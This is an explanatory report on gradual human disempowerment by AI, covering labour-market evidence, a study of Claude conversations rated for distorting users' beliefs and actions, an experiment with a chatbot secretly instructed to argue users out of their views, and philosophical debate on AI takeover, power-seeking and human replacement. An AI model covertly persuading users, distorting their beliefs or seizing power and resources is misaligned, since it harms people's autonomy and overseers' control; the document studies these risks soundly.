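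Laboratories may also keep people for reasons other than need. In *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Faisal (2026) recounts a November interview in which the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains and stressed that people would keep oversight. If DeepMind's models would be worse without human oversight, the company still needs people. If the models would be just as good, only company policy protects the role, and close competition gives DeepMind a reason to change that policy.

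The strongest evidence that AI laboratories still need people is that AI appears to be less reliable in real work than benchmark-based forecasts imply. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. One extrapolation implied that by September the best models could complete tasks that take a person 26.7 hours, with 80% success. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate for real work at OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google, which implies tasks of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam discusses the objection that these estimates would be too low if researchers gave agents tasks that nobody could have done. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tentatively reports that agents still struggle with research questions that have no clearly defined answer.

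### Is supervision a lasting job?

Most employers are far behind the laboratories. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing for a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In interviews between 2023 and 2025, they found that workers who used generative AI spent less time doing tasks and more time overseeing them. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital network, a tool drafted replies to patients' messages for doctors and nurses to edit. The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb used AI to draft parts of its applications for drug approval, hoping to shorten the process from about six months to three or four.

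The companies generally kept a person in the process, and Armstrong and Shah saw no significant layoffs linked to the technology. Human expertise still mattered a great deal in some of these jobs. A novice at the drug company could not safely use the drafting tool because she would not know when it was wrong.

The sample limits how far this result applies. Most of the companies were large and long established, and the interviews were often with managers rather than the people whose jobs had changed. AI agents appeared only near the end of the research. Armstrong and Shah acknowledge that the biggest changes might come from new companies that organise work differently, and that their findings do not cover the next three years. They also heard that hiring of junior software engineers had slowed, but could not tell whether AI had already replaced some of that work or employers expected it to.

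Human supervision of machines can last. Pilots have worked with autopilots since the 1950s and still fly every airliner. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, but their number has since grown. But better equipment did eliminate the jobs of the flight engineer, navigator and radio operator, who often flew alongside the two pilots on long-distance airliners in the early 1950s.

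Offices could follow the same course as machines become more reliable. Suppose that each day an agent does ten tasks and a supervisor can deal with 20 failures. She can supervise ten agents if one task in five fails, and 100 if one in 50 does. A company with 1,000 agents then needs 10 supervisors instead of 100, unless it finds ten times as much work for agents. Each remaining supervisor has more bargaining power, since 100 agents depend on her, but the other 90 have lost theirs.

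The more harm a mistake would do, the more reliable AI must be before an employer can remove the last human supervisor. ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) covers a separate MIT study, which found that by 2029 AI could produce work of minimally sufficient quality 80–95% of the time on most of the tasks examined. A retailer might accept a 5% error rate in its product descriptions and stop reviewing them. But if each section of a 100-section drug application independently had a 5% chance of containing an error, the chance that every section was right would be only 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰).

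A supervisor can also lose her influence while keeping her job. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes a paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi. They argue that people pay less attention when an agent keeps asking for approval, and that long reliance on automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it. Training is also a problem, because doctors learn to spot a bad draft by writing their own notes, and future doctors may write far fewer. If they miss the errors, the hospital will lose little by removing them.

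Some evidence suggests that people still check AI's answers most where checking matters. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when the work needed more expertise. But a scientist who asked for nothing further may have checked the answer elsewhere or just believed it.

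Employers could test whether their human reviewers make a difference. A hospital could plant harmless errors in a few draft messages and count how many its doctors catch. A retailer could publish a random half of its product descriptions without review and compare complaints and sales. If the two halves did equally well, the reviewers would be unnecessary by those measures.

### US jobs and pay

National figures show little sign so far that employers have stopped needing people. HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, so it could stay low even if employers needed fewer people.

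Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers ordinarily lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Goldman also estimated that construction jobs tied to data centres were 319,000 above trend. The layoff count depends on what companies choose to announce. One executive may cite AI rather than admit to weak sales, while another may keep quiet about AI to avoid a backlash. The count also misses jobs that companies decided not to fill.

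Those missing jobs are most likely to affect people starting their careers, but even there the timing doesn't fit AI well as the cause. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) cites research led by Morgan Frank on entry-level work that AI could plausibly do. Hiring conditions began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and nearly half of a 16% decline had happened by June 2023. Frank and his colleagues mainly blame higher interest rates and cuts at technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic. This explanation is convincing for the early decline, but AI could have contributed more to the later part.

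Pay gives more reason for concern. In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) that 2026 was on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

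Labour-share figures vary with what they include, so a figure ten percentage points below the "about 60%" that people cited in 2025 does not necessarily mean that workers lost that much in a year. Employee pay excludes the income of self-employed people, such as a plumber who runs her own business, even though much of that income is payment for work. Gross domestic income includes sales taxes and the money needed to replace worn-out equipment, which some measures exclude.

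In a hypothetical economy with an income of 100, employees receive 50, the self-employed 8, and owners of capital 18 in profits, rent and interest. Another 7 goes to taxes on production and sales, and 17 covers wear on buildings and machines. Employee pay is 50% of the total. Counting 5 of the self-employed income as payment for work and leaving out the taxes raises labour's share to 55/93, or 59%. Leaving out the wear as well raises it to 55/76, or 72%. The share therefore depends on what is counted as pay and as income, even when nobody's work or pay changes.

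A real fall in labour's share of income can have causes other than AI replacing people. Profits usually rise faster than pay in a boom and drop faster in a recession. Higher rents, a shift towards self-employment, or growth in industries that employ few people would also lower the share. Data centres lower it too, because their chips wear out or become obsolete quickly and replacing them takes up more of gross income. A smaller share need not mean lower pay, as long as total income grows.

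Labour's share of income, at near half, is still far above its level in Restrepo's final economy, where losing half of all workers cut output by just 0.5%. In a simple textbook model where labour receives half of income, output varies with the square root of the number of workers, so losing half of them would cut output by about 29%. The immediate loss in a real economy would probably be much greater, since hospitals and power stations would need time to reorganise.

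### Signs that people are becoming less necessary

Employers in 2026 still need people, but the share of research tasks that agents can finish alone has risen fast enough that the next few years should provide evidence about whether this will last. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track measures including AI's share of economic output and its role in major corporate decisions, but do not say at what levels governments should act. A rise in either measure could mean only that people were producing more with better tools.

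Falling pay in jobs that agents have largely taken over would be stronger evidence for the argument, especially if it continued through a period of growth and the workers could not find similar pay elsewhere. It would also be stronger evidence if companies removed their supervisors without losing quality or sales. The argument would look weaker if agents became much more reliable while the companies that used them most kept adding staff at rising pay. OpenAI, for example, was still hiring in 2026 and linked part of the growth in its safety research to new hires.

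A strike at a heavily automated company would test more directly whether it still needs its workers. It would need them if customers noticed within hours and managers offered better terms, but not if it kept running for months with no loss of output.

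## What 1.5 million chatbot conversations show about handing over decisions

People can keep their jobs, votes and money and still lose influence if they let a machine decide how to use them. Someone might ask a chatbot whether to leave her husband or which candidate to vote for, and then do whatever it suggests. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million conversations between the public and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain worked at Anthropic. Their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

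### Beliefs, judgements and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could cause *reality distortion* by convincing him that the forest is only scrubland, or *value judgement distortion* by pressing him into ranking jobs above wildlife when he doesn't believe that. It would be *action distortion* if he wanted to save the forest but was short of time and submitted a chatbot-written public comment that misstated his position.

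Disempowerment in this sense differs from losing command over resources or outcomes. A prisoner who understands his circumstances and acts on his values counts as empowered, while a billionaire who sends whatever a chatbot drafts may not. Losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering either, since a driver who relies on satellite navigation can no longer steer by the stars but still goes where she wants.

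Researchers can rarely tell someone's values from a transcript, so the study mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, or whether a conversation could plausibly lead to one of these distortions. Sharma and colleagues compare this with a visit to a doctor, who could disempower a patient, even if he never does, because he controls her prescriptions and much of what she knows about her own health.

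### How Claude rated the conversations

The sample contained 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers used Clio, an Anthropic tool in which AI models read the conversations and researchers see only the results. A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance to the study, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for each type of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also described what happened in the conversations, and Clio grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group. Quotations in those summaries are illustrations, not users' exact words.

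To check Claude's ratings, a person rated 50 conversations from a separate set that users had chosen to share as feedback. Claude gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because a rater who answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

### Rare, but concentrated

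The rates for severe potential come from Anthropic's own summary of the study. The last column applies them to 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues consider a conservative figure for a popular chatbot.

| Potential for | Severe cases | Per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | About 1 in 1,300 | About 76,000 |
| Value judgement distortion | About 1 in 2,100 | About 48,000 |
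| Action distortion | About 1 in 6,000 | About 17,000 |

One conversation can appear in more than one row, so the rows do not add up to a total. They also count conversations, not people. Conversations with severe reality distortion potential were more common among users who were in distress, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. If these conversations occurred at random, someone who had five conversations a day would have one about every 260 days, but most people probably never have one and a few may have many. The study looked at each conversation in isolation, so it does not show how many each person had.

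The severe rates are also hard to verify. About 1,140 conversations in the sample, or 1 in 1,300, were rated as having severe potential for reality distortion. If the process wrongly gave that rating to one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 750 of those ratings would be mistakes, and a test on 50 conversations could not detect an error rate that small. The screening model also made errors in the other direction. In a separate test, it threw out almost 12% of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues offer their figures as a broad picture, not precise estimates.

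Differences between topics are large enough to be more convincing. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations. (The 8% includes moderate cases, so it isn't comparable with the rates in the table.)

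In one typical pattern, a user asks Claude what to say to someone he is dating. Claude writes the whole message, including the emojis, and tells him to wait three or four hours before sending it. He sends it more or less unchanged, reports the reply and asks for the next message, sometimes for 100 exchanges or more. Anthropic stresses that Claude is not pushing these users, who ask for the scripts it writes.

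Sending a chatbot's draft unchanged doesn't prove that the user has lost anything, since the draft may say exactly what a shy person meant. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user returning to say that the message "wasn't me". They found signs of action distortion in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270, and of reality distortion in 0.048%, or about 720. They regard these as minimum figures, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may not go back and tell it so. However, they had only a handful of real examples to test this part of the method on.

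### Approval, and a rise with several explanations

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For every type of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher proportion of thumbs up than average. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values. It stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. People's approval doesn't show whether dependence harms them, but it makes them less likely to complain.

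Approval can also affect how companies train chatbots. Developers often use a *preference model*, which predicts the answers people will like and rewards a chatbot for giving them. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude produce 32 answers to each and picked the ones that a standard preference model scored highest. Selecting answers this way made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common.

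Anthropic keeps feedback conversations longer than ordinary ones, so they also cover a longer period. Among more than 500,000 of them from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025. This was soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise continued for months, so the new models probably don't fully explain it. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or different people may have started using it.

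The rise could even be a side effect of better models. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, including 500 where Claude failed at a task and 40 with disempowerment potential. If Claude improves and the failures drop to 100, users rate only 600 conversations, still including 40 with disempowerment potential. Their share rises from 4% to 6.7%. Sharma and colleagues found that the rate also rose within riskier topics, so a shift towards those topics was not the only cause, but they could not separate the other explanations.

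### From private messages to public influence

Sharma and colleagues connect these conversations to society as a whole by arguing that people will have to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI systems working alone. Such a team might express its human member's values poorly and still win because it is faster or more capable. For example, a magazine might have ten columnists who each write two columns a week. If five of them started using AI to write ten each and let it generate most of the opinions, 50 of the magazine's 60 weekly columns would contain mainly opinions generated by AI, even though nobody had lost a job and half the columnists still thought for themselves.

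For this to happen widely, people must give up their judgement at work, and doing so must help them outcompete those who don't. The Claude study offers little evidence of either. It did not measure anyone's output or sales, and the highest rates were in private life, where letting Claude write to a girlfriend, for example, gives nobody a commercial advantage. The low rate for software is not very reassuring, though, because the study excluded purely technical conversations and looked for decisions that involve values. It could have missed ethical decisions that look technical, such as a programmer accepting Claude's default for how long to keep customers' medical records.

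In a later pilot scheme that Anthropic describes, Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab used the same privacy tool to study roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. In more than half, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. But in nearly three-quarters, people set the direction while Claude assisted, and they usually adapted what it wrote. This is evidence against the idea that users are surrendering their judgement wholesale, but it is not conclusive, because users varied in how well they understood Claude's work, and the tool can misclassify conversations if researchers word a question badly.

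Both studies cover only Claude. Other chatbots behave differently and attract different users, so their rates could be much higher or lower. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions so that other companies could repeat the analysis. Their own figures describe models that are now a year old, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A chatbot's owner might also try to influence people who never asked for its opinion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with a chatbot they built and 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks getting to know the chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment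 to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

The covert campaign moved opinion on a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The margin of error for the campaign ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so its true effect could be zero, although a broader set of three questions showed a small effect.

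One reason for the difference is that the covert chatbot had few chances to make its case. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40% of the group still never saw an argument. Even among people who saw one, the estimated effect was only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

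If both estimates are accurate, moving everyone by 1 point has the same total effect as moving one user in 21 by 21 points. A company that wanted to change public opinion would therefore have more effect by arguing openly with 5% of its users, though outsiders could detect this much more easily. The comparison may overstate the effect of open persuasion, because Velez and colleagues measured it straight after the conversation. In a separate test, participants discussed social media with a chatbot that favoured it, and about 40% of the effect had gone three weeks later. However, the researchers deliberately restrained their covert instructions, and a determined company could also train its model to be more persuasive.

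The experiment makes it seem more important that users in the Claude study asked for the verdicts they received. Chatbots seem to have much more influence over people who want to discuss a question than over people who were talking about something else. People still rarely discuss elections with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in late September 2026, when about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. Conversations about relationships and health, where the potential for disempowerment was highest, are more common.

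### Auditing who decides

Chatbot conversations reveal little about influence inside a bank or a ministry, where groups make the decisions. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose measuring that influence with the mathematics of voting. They call a group a *decisive coalition* if its members can settle a matter by agreeing, and a *minimal* one if it would no longer have that power without every member.

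Suppose a bank's loan committee has five human members and decides by majority. Any three of them form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten possible coalitions, all human. If AI systems take over two seats, only one all-human coalition remains. If they take a third, none remains, and the AI systems can outvote the people. A decision still takes three votes, so to notice the change an auditor has to look at who can cast them.

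AI can also gain influence without having a vote. If software chooses five loan applications out of 200 for a committee of five people, the list of voters doesn't change, but 195 applicants are ruled out before anyone votes. Moon and Boudreaux call this *agenda control*. In their model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. A human dictator would also fit that description, which is another reason to record who belongs to the coalition. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider setting a minimum level of human participation in areas such as military decisions and critical infrastructure.

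In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux says he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. He wants to track trends such as how often people override a machine's recommendation, how long they have to decide and how many tasks the machine handles.

A drop in the override rate doesn't show whether people have stopped checking the software. Suppose a loan officer used to overrule it in 8 cases out of 100 and now overrules it in 2. If the software used to make ten mistakes per 100 cases and now makes two, she is doing her job as well as ever. If it still makes ten, she has probably stopped checking. To tell the difference, an auditor would also have to find out how many recommendations were wrong.

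### An index of lost influence

A planned Gradual Disempowerment Index would cover society more widely. Duvenaud said in his August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that the people working on it included Deger Turan, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and runs the forecasting platform Metaculus. They want to turn the thesis into concrete questions, so that experts and skilled forecasters can disagree by giving probabilities instead of having to write a paper. In July 2026 Metaculus listed indexes on the spread of AI, readiness for artificial general intelligence and threats to US democracy, but none on disempowerment. An informal website, *Tracking AI Influence*, already gathers some indicators.

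Duvenaud acknowledged that choosing the questions is hard. He had suggested tracking sexually transmitted diseases, because a steep fall might mean that people had withdrawn from one another into virtual reality, but it might also mean that medicine had improved. The share of national income that goes to people seems a safer measure, but using it would require deciding whether a partly artificial being counts as a person. He expects interested parties to fight over such definitions because so much money would depend on them.

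Figures for AI use have a similar weakness, according to *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Two programmers might both let AI write all their code. One reads and understands it and sends a third of it back, while the other accepts everything because she can no longer follow it. Both would count as 100% adoption, so the post suggests combining adoption figures with interviews of users.

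## A prosperous population without influence: disempowerment compared with harm

Even a reliable index of lost influence would not show whether the loss was bad for anyone. Imagine a country called Merrow, where machines run the farms, hospitals, companies and courts. Its ten million people are healthy, rich and safe, and they choose their own partners, hobbies and meals. They also vote, publish newspapers and go shopping, but the laws are the same whichever party wins, companies sell mainly to other companies, and machines make and select nearly all the culture. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar state, with less crime and better public services than today's, whose citizens have no practical way to change its course.

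### Four combinations

Merrow's people are disempowered but not harmed. History offers milder examples of that combination and examples of the other three.

| | Not harmed | Harmed |
|---|---|---|
| With influence | Norwegians, whose elected governments saved much of the country's oil money | Athenians, whose assembly voted in 415 BC to invade Sicily and lost most of the force it sent |
| Without influence | Omanis after 1970, whose health improved greatly under a sultan they could not vote out | Ukrainian peasants in 1932–33, millions of whom starved after the Soviet state seized their grain |

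Influence seems to protect people from the worst outcomes, though the Athenians used theirs disastrously. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine had ever happened in a working democracy with a free press. This makes Merrow hard to judge, because someone's dislike of the idea may come from expecting its good fortune to end.

### When machines gain power, do people lose it?

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes two kinds of power. *Power over* someone is the ability to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't. *Power to* is the ability to do a wide range of things, such as cure a disease or build a house. Bales argues that we confuse the two if we assume that any power machines have is power people have lost.

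A basketball coach has power over her players, but she doesn't disempower them if they agree to it and she uses it to help them. Bales calls illegitimate power over others *domination*, and in domination one side's gain is always the other's loss. But both sides can gain power to do things. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer can do more with the money she earns, and her patients can do more because they are well.

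The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, energy and computers help with almost any goal. This argument is about their power to do things, so concluding that people would lose out takes a further step. Bales considers two such steps.

Machines might control people to use their labour or stop them from interfering. They would have to be strong enough to do this, but still weak enough to benefit from human work or be threatened by human anger. Force would also have to work better for them than trade, which is uncertain because people could fight back with their own AI systems.

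Machines might instead take the land, energy and materials that people need, without controlling anybody. How much they took would depend on their goals. A system that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit, always has a use for more, while one that only has to advise on a single share trade within the next minute needs very little.

Bales ends with ten claims about AI systems' goals, abilities and circumstances. People could lose power even if some claims were false, and might keep it even if all were true. But the case for a radical loss of power relies heavily on the stronger claims, and he considers the existing arguments for those speculative.

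His analysis implies that becoming unnecessary could leave Merrow's people freer from control but less safe. Machines that need nothing from people and face no threat from them have little reason to control them but, as he notes, also have one less reason to avoid harming them.

Bales writes about AI systems that actively seize power, whereas Merrow's people might have handed it over one convenient step at a time, but his terms still fit. Merrow's people are *disenfranchised*, because they have no influence over the shape of their civilisation, but not *incapacitated*, because they can still build good lives. In Bales's much larger example, people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation of their own.

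### More abilities, less influence

Suppose Merrow used to produce 100 units of goods a year, and its people decided what to do with all of them. It now produces 100,000, and its people decide what to do with 1,000 of them. If prices haven't changed, they can do ten times as much as before, although their share of output has fallen from 100% to 1%.

How much people's smaller share matters depends on what they want to buy. With ten times the budget, they can buy ten times as many violins, but they can't save a stretch of coast if the machines offer 99,000 units for it. If the machines also outbid people for food and energy, people would be harmed as well as disempowered.

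Helping one person can also disempower another, even when nobody means any harm. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports experiments in which an AI assistant, by helping its user, significantly reduced a bystander's control over their surroundings. Having the assistant give both people equal weight largely fixed this, but the user then did significantly worse.

Kulveit and colleagues compare a future human culture with the cultures of many Indigenous peoples in North America today. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work, and digital media have spread knowledge and strengthened ties between tribes. In some ways these cultures are more vibrant than ever, yet they have little influence in the states around them.

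The comparison leaves out how that happened. Governments and settlers took land and broke treaties, and officials sent children to boarding schools that punished them for speaking their own languages. From 1885 to 1951 Canada banned the potlatch, a ceremonial feast of peoples on the Pacific coast. Indigenous peoples suffered these harms while they were losing influence, and they had little say over the governments responsible. Some of the later revival came after they had fought for and regained rights, and hundreds of tribal nations now govern many of their own affairs. Their history is reasonable evidence that a culture can flourish with little power over the society around it, but poor evidence that losing power is safe.

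### Depending on someone else's goodwill

Suppose Merrow's machines could cut off any family's food but have never done so. On one old view of freedom, the family is still unfree, like a Roman slave whose easygoing master let him do much as he liked, because he could do so only with the master's permission. Pettit (2026) builds on this tradition in *Domination and Subordination*, arguing that a person is dominated if another agent has the power to interfere more or less at will in the choices that matter for a good life, even if it never uses that power. His modern example is an employee whose boss lets her speak but could fire her for her political opinions. In his view, free people can look one another in the eye without any good reason for fear or deference.

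The philosopher Robert Sparrow concluded from Pettit's earlier work that even a friendly superintelligent AI would leave people in the position of well-treated pets. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that being dominated by the right kind of agent may not be so bad. He points out that Sparrow's reasoning would also count against a perfectly good God, who could overrule anybody.

Luck then imagines that people become decadent and fearful, and decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten them. A friendly AI that can never act against human interests has to let this happen, while one that can does step in. Luck prefers the future in which the AI steps in, although people are less free in it. He also mentions parents, who have power over their children that the children cannot control.

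This is a good argument that freedom from domination can't be the only thing that matters. It is a weaker justification for Merrow, whose people aren't planning an atrocity. Merrow's people would also stay dependent all their lives, whereas children grow up. Luck himself is not especially confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent.

People normally deal with domination by changing institutions. An unelected body such as a central bank has considerable power, but the government and the public can still understand its decisions, object to them and overrule them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that this ability is why such bodies don't dominate people, to the extent that they don't. If machines made decisions far beyond anyone's understanding, people would lose this ability, and a new mandate or new officials would not restore it.

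### Would the law protect them?

One reply is that everyone already lives among others who could easily overpower them. A woman living alone could not defend herself if the rest of the country turned on her, but she feels safe because the law protects her. Retired people do no paid work and can live comfortably on savings and pensions. Perhaps people could live just as safely among much more powerful machines, as long as the machines respected property and contracts.

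Pettit argues that the woman in the cottage is not dominated because no group that could attack her at will exists yet. Her fellow citizens might conceivably band together against her, but that possibility should worry her only as much as it is likely. Merrow's people would be in a similar position if the machines were millions of separate systems with competing aims, but in a much worse one if the machines were already acting together or took orders from one owner.

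For Pettit, citizens also have to control the law. He imagines a government deciding to build a prison near a woman's home. She is protected against the state's power if she has good reason to think the decision was tough luck, and that the system would have produced it even if nobody in authority had been hostile to her. He thinks this requires citizens to share control of the government fairly equally, by choosing who governs and by challenging decisions in the courts, the media and the streets. Merrow could have the same laws as a good democracy, but its people would have no such control over whether those laws lasted.

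The machines might keep the laws because they would probably need property rules to trade with one another, and seizing people's houses could weaken the rules that protected their factories. But legal systems have often protected some groups much better than others. American settlers could generally rely on their land titles against one another. In 1823, however, the US Supreme Court held that Indigenous nations could occupy their land but not sell it to private buyers. Machines also wouldn't expect to become human, whereas younger voters protect pensioners partly because they expect to grow old themselves.

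### Self-government, lost potential and mistakes

Even if the law protected everyone perfectly, Merrow's people would not be running their own country, because the law stays the same no matter how many of them change their minds. In an ordinary democracy, one voter among ten million almost never changes a result, but enough voters together can change the law.

People might also stop making up their own minds. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines "happy slaves" who let an AI system pick their dinner, job, partner and political candidate, and argues that citizens without autonomy cannot vote freely.

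It may also matter whether people control the machines. Pettit's paper is a reply to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the main complaint against such arrangements is that they make some people inferior to others. For Kolodny, a person cannot be inferior in this sense to a collective or artificial body. On his view, Merrow's people would have a serious complaint if 200 owners controlled the machines, but perhaps not if nobody did. On Pettit's view, they could be dominated in either case.

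The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes some futures that their inhabitants would be happy with. Kulveit and colleagues cite him when they argue that losing the ability to direct the economy would be an enormous loss of potential even if living standards didn't fall. In Merrow, the machines use 99,000 units a year that might have gone towards things people cared about.

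The size of that loss depends partly on what the machines do with the resources. It also depends on whether morality is "insatiable", a question Bales raises about his galaxy example. If a flourishing Earth is enough, losing the rest of the galaxy matters little, but if more good lives always make the world better, almost everything of value could be lost while everyone on Earth was content. This could happen without making anyone alive worse off than before, so many people would hesitate to call it harm.

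The possibility of mistakes is a stronger reason to object, because it doesn't require anyone to value influence for its own sake. Merrow's machines may be following instructions people gave them long ago. If Americans had fixed such instructions in 1800, the machines might still be enforcing slavery. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a serious mistake enters the rules. Over the next 100 years, people would spend an average of fewer than five years living with a mistake if they can correct each one within five years, but about 37 years if they can never correct any. Without correction, the chance that they are living with a mistake also keeps rising.

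### The welfarist reply

A *welfarist* thinks that how good an outcome is depends only on how well people's lives go. She can accept the argument about mistakes, since it concerns future welfare, and part of Pettit's argument, because a kind master may turn cruel. But if Merrow's good fortune is secure, she sees nothing wrong with the lack of influence in itself. She can say that people recoil from it because powerless populations have so often been treated badly that it is hard to believe in one that is permanently safe.

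This is persuasive if welfare means health, comfort and pleasure. Some philosophers think a good life also includes having some influence over one's own society. If they are right, Merrow's people were never doing quite as well as they seemed.

People sometimes give up political influence for money. Nearly nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreign nationals with no vote there, and many of them moved for higher pay. But they generally keep their citizenship elsewhere and most expect to go home, so their choice is weak evidence of what they would accept if they could never leave.

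### Lending power and losing it

The Roman Republic sometimes appointed a dictator in an emergency, normally for no more than six months. In 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. An ordinary Roman might have had equally little influence on any given day under either, but an emergency dictator had to give the power back.

Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar distinction for AI, between how much influence people have now and how likely they are to avoid losing it permanently. People with little influence now can still have a good chance of avoiding its permanent loss. To keep meaningful influence, they need working institutions through which they can change the machines' objectives, challenge decisions and revise the whole arrangement. They don't need to supervise every decision or understand every machine.

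A formal right to regain control isn't enough. Suppose Merrow's constitution lets voters dismiss the machines by referendum. If it would take ten years to train people to run the water and food supply, and stored food would last six months, no sensible voter would use that right. Voters could use it next week if trained staff and a rival system stood ready. Daily life might look the same in both cases, so a survey of residents' health, income and current influence wouldn't show the difference.

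It is also hard to show that a loss is permanent. Fifty years without influence would show that recovery was slow, but to show that it was impossible, someone would have to explain what was blocking every realistic way to regain influence. The worst version of Merrow, in which the loss is permanent, is therefore also the hardest to identify in time, while the revocable version might be a reasonable choice.

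### If other minds take over

Merrow's people might also disappear peacefully. If each generation were two-thirds the size of the one before, ten million people would dwindle to none in about 40 generations, or roughly 1,200 years. No one would have to die early, and the machines could go on trading and building.

If the machines had no experiences, Merrow would become the society without conscious beings that Bostrom described. 80,000 Hours lists replacement by unconscious machines as one way the future could lose most of its value. A welfarist would agree, because nobody's life would be going well, however much the machines produced. But the philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody ever saw either. Even someone who agrees with Moore might think that such beauty wouldn't make up for the loss of ten million people.

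Many people would judge human disempowerment differently if the machines were conscious and had good lives. A welfarist who counts all minds equally could consider a future full of such machines as good as a human one, or better. Some people who hold this view compare humanity with Europe's aristocrats, who lost much of their relative power as industry grew. Few people now regret that, because so many others gained. The comparison fits a future in which humans share power better than one in which they are replaced, because the aristocrats' descendants became ordinary citizens with the same votes as everyone else.

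Bales adds that if conscious machines existed and outnumbered people, it might be fair for them to have most of the influence, but it doesn't follow that people should create them knowing that this would be the result. 80,000 Hours likewise distinguishes a considered decision to leave the future to "worthy descendants" from drifting into a handover that few people would endorse.

Sienicki and Sienicki treat human extinction as an existential catastrophe on the assumption that it would also end humanity's prospects. They accept that successors might carry those prospects on, but say that anyone relying on this must define what would count as continuity. Machines might preserve human languages and laws but care about nothing people cared about, or share human values but live in a way no person would recognise.

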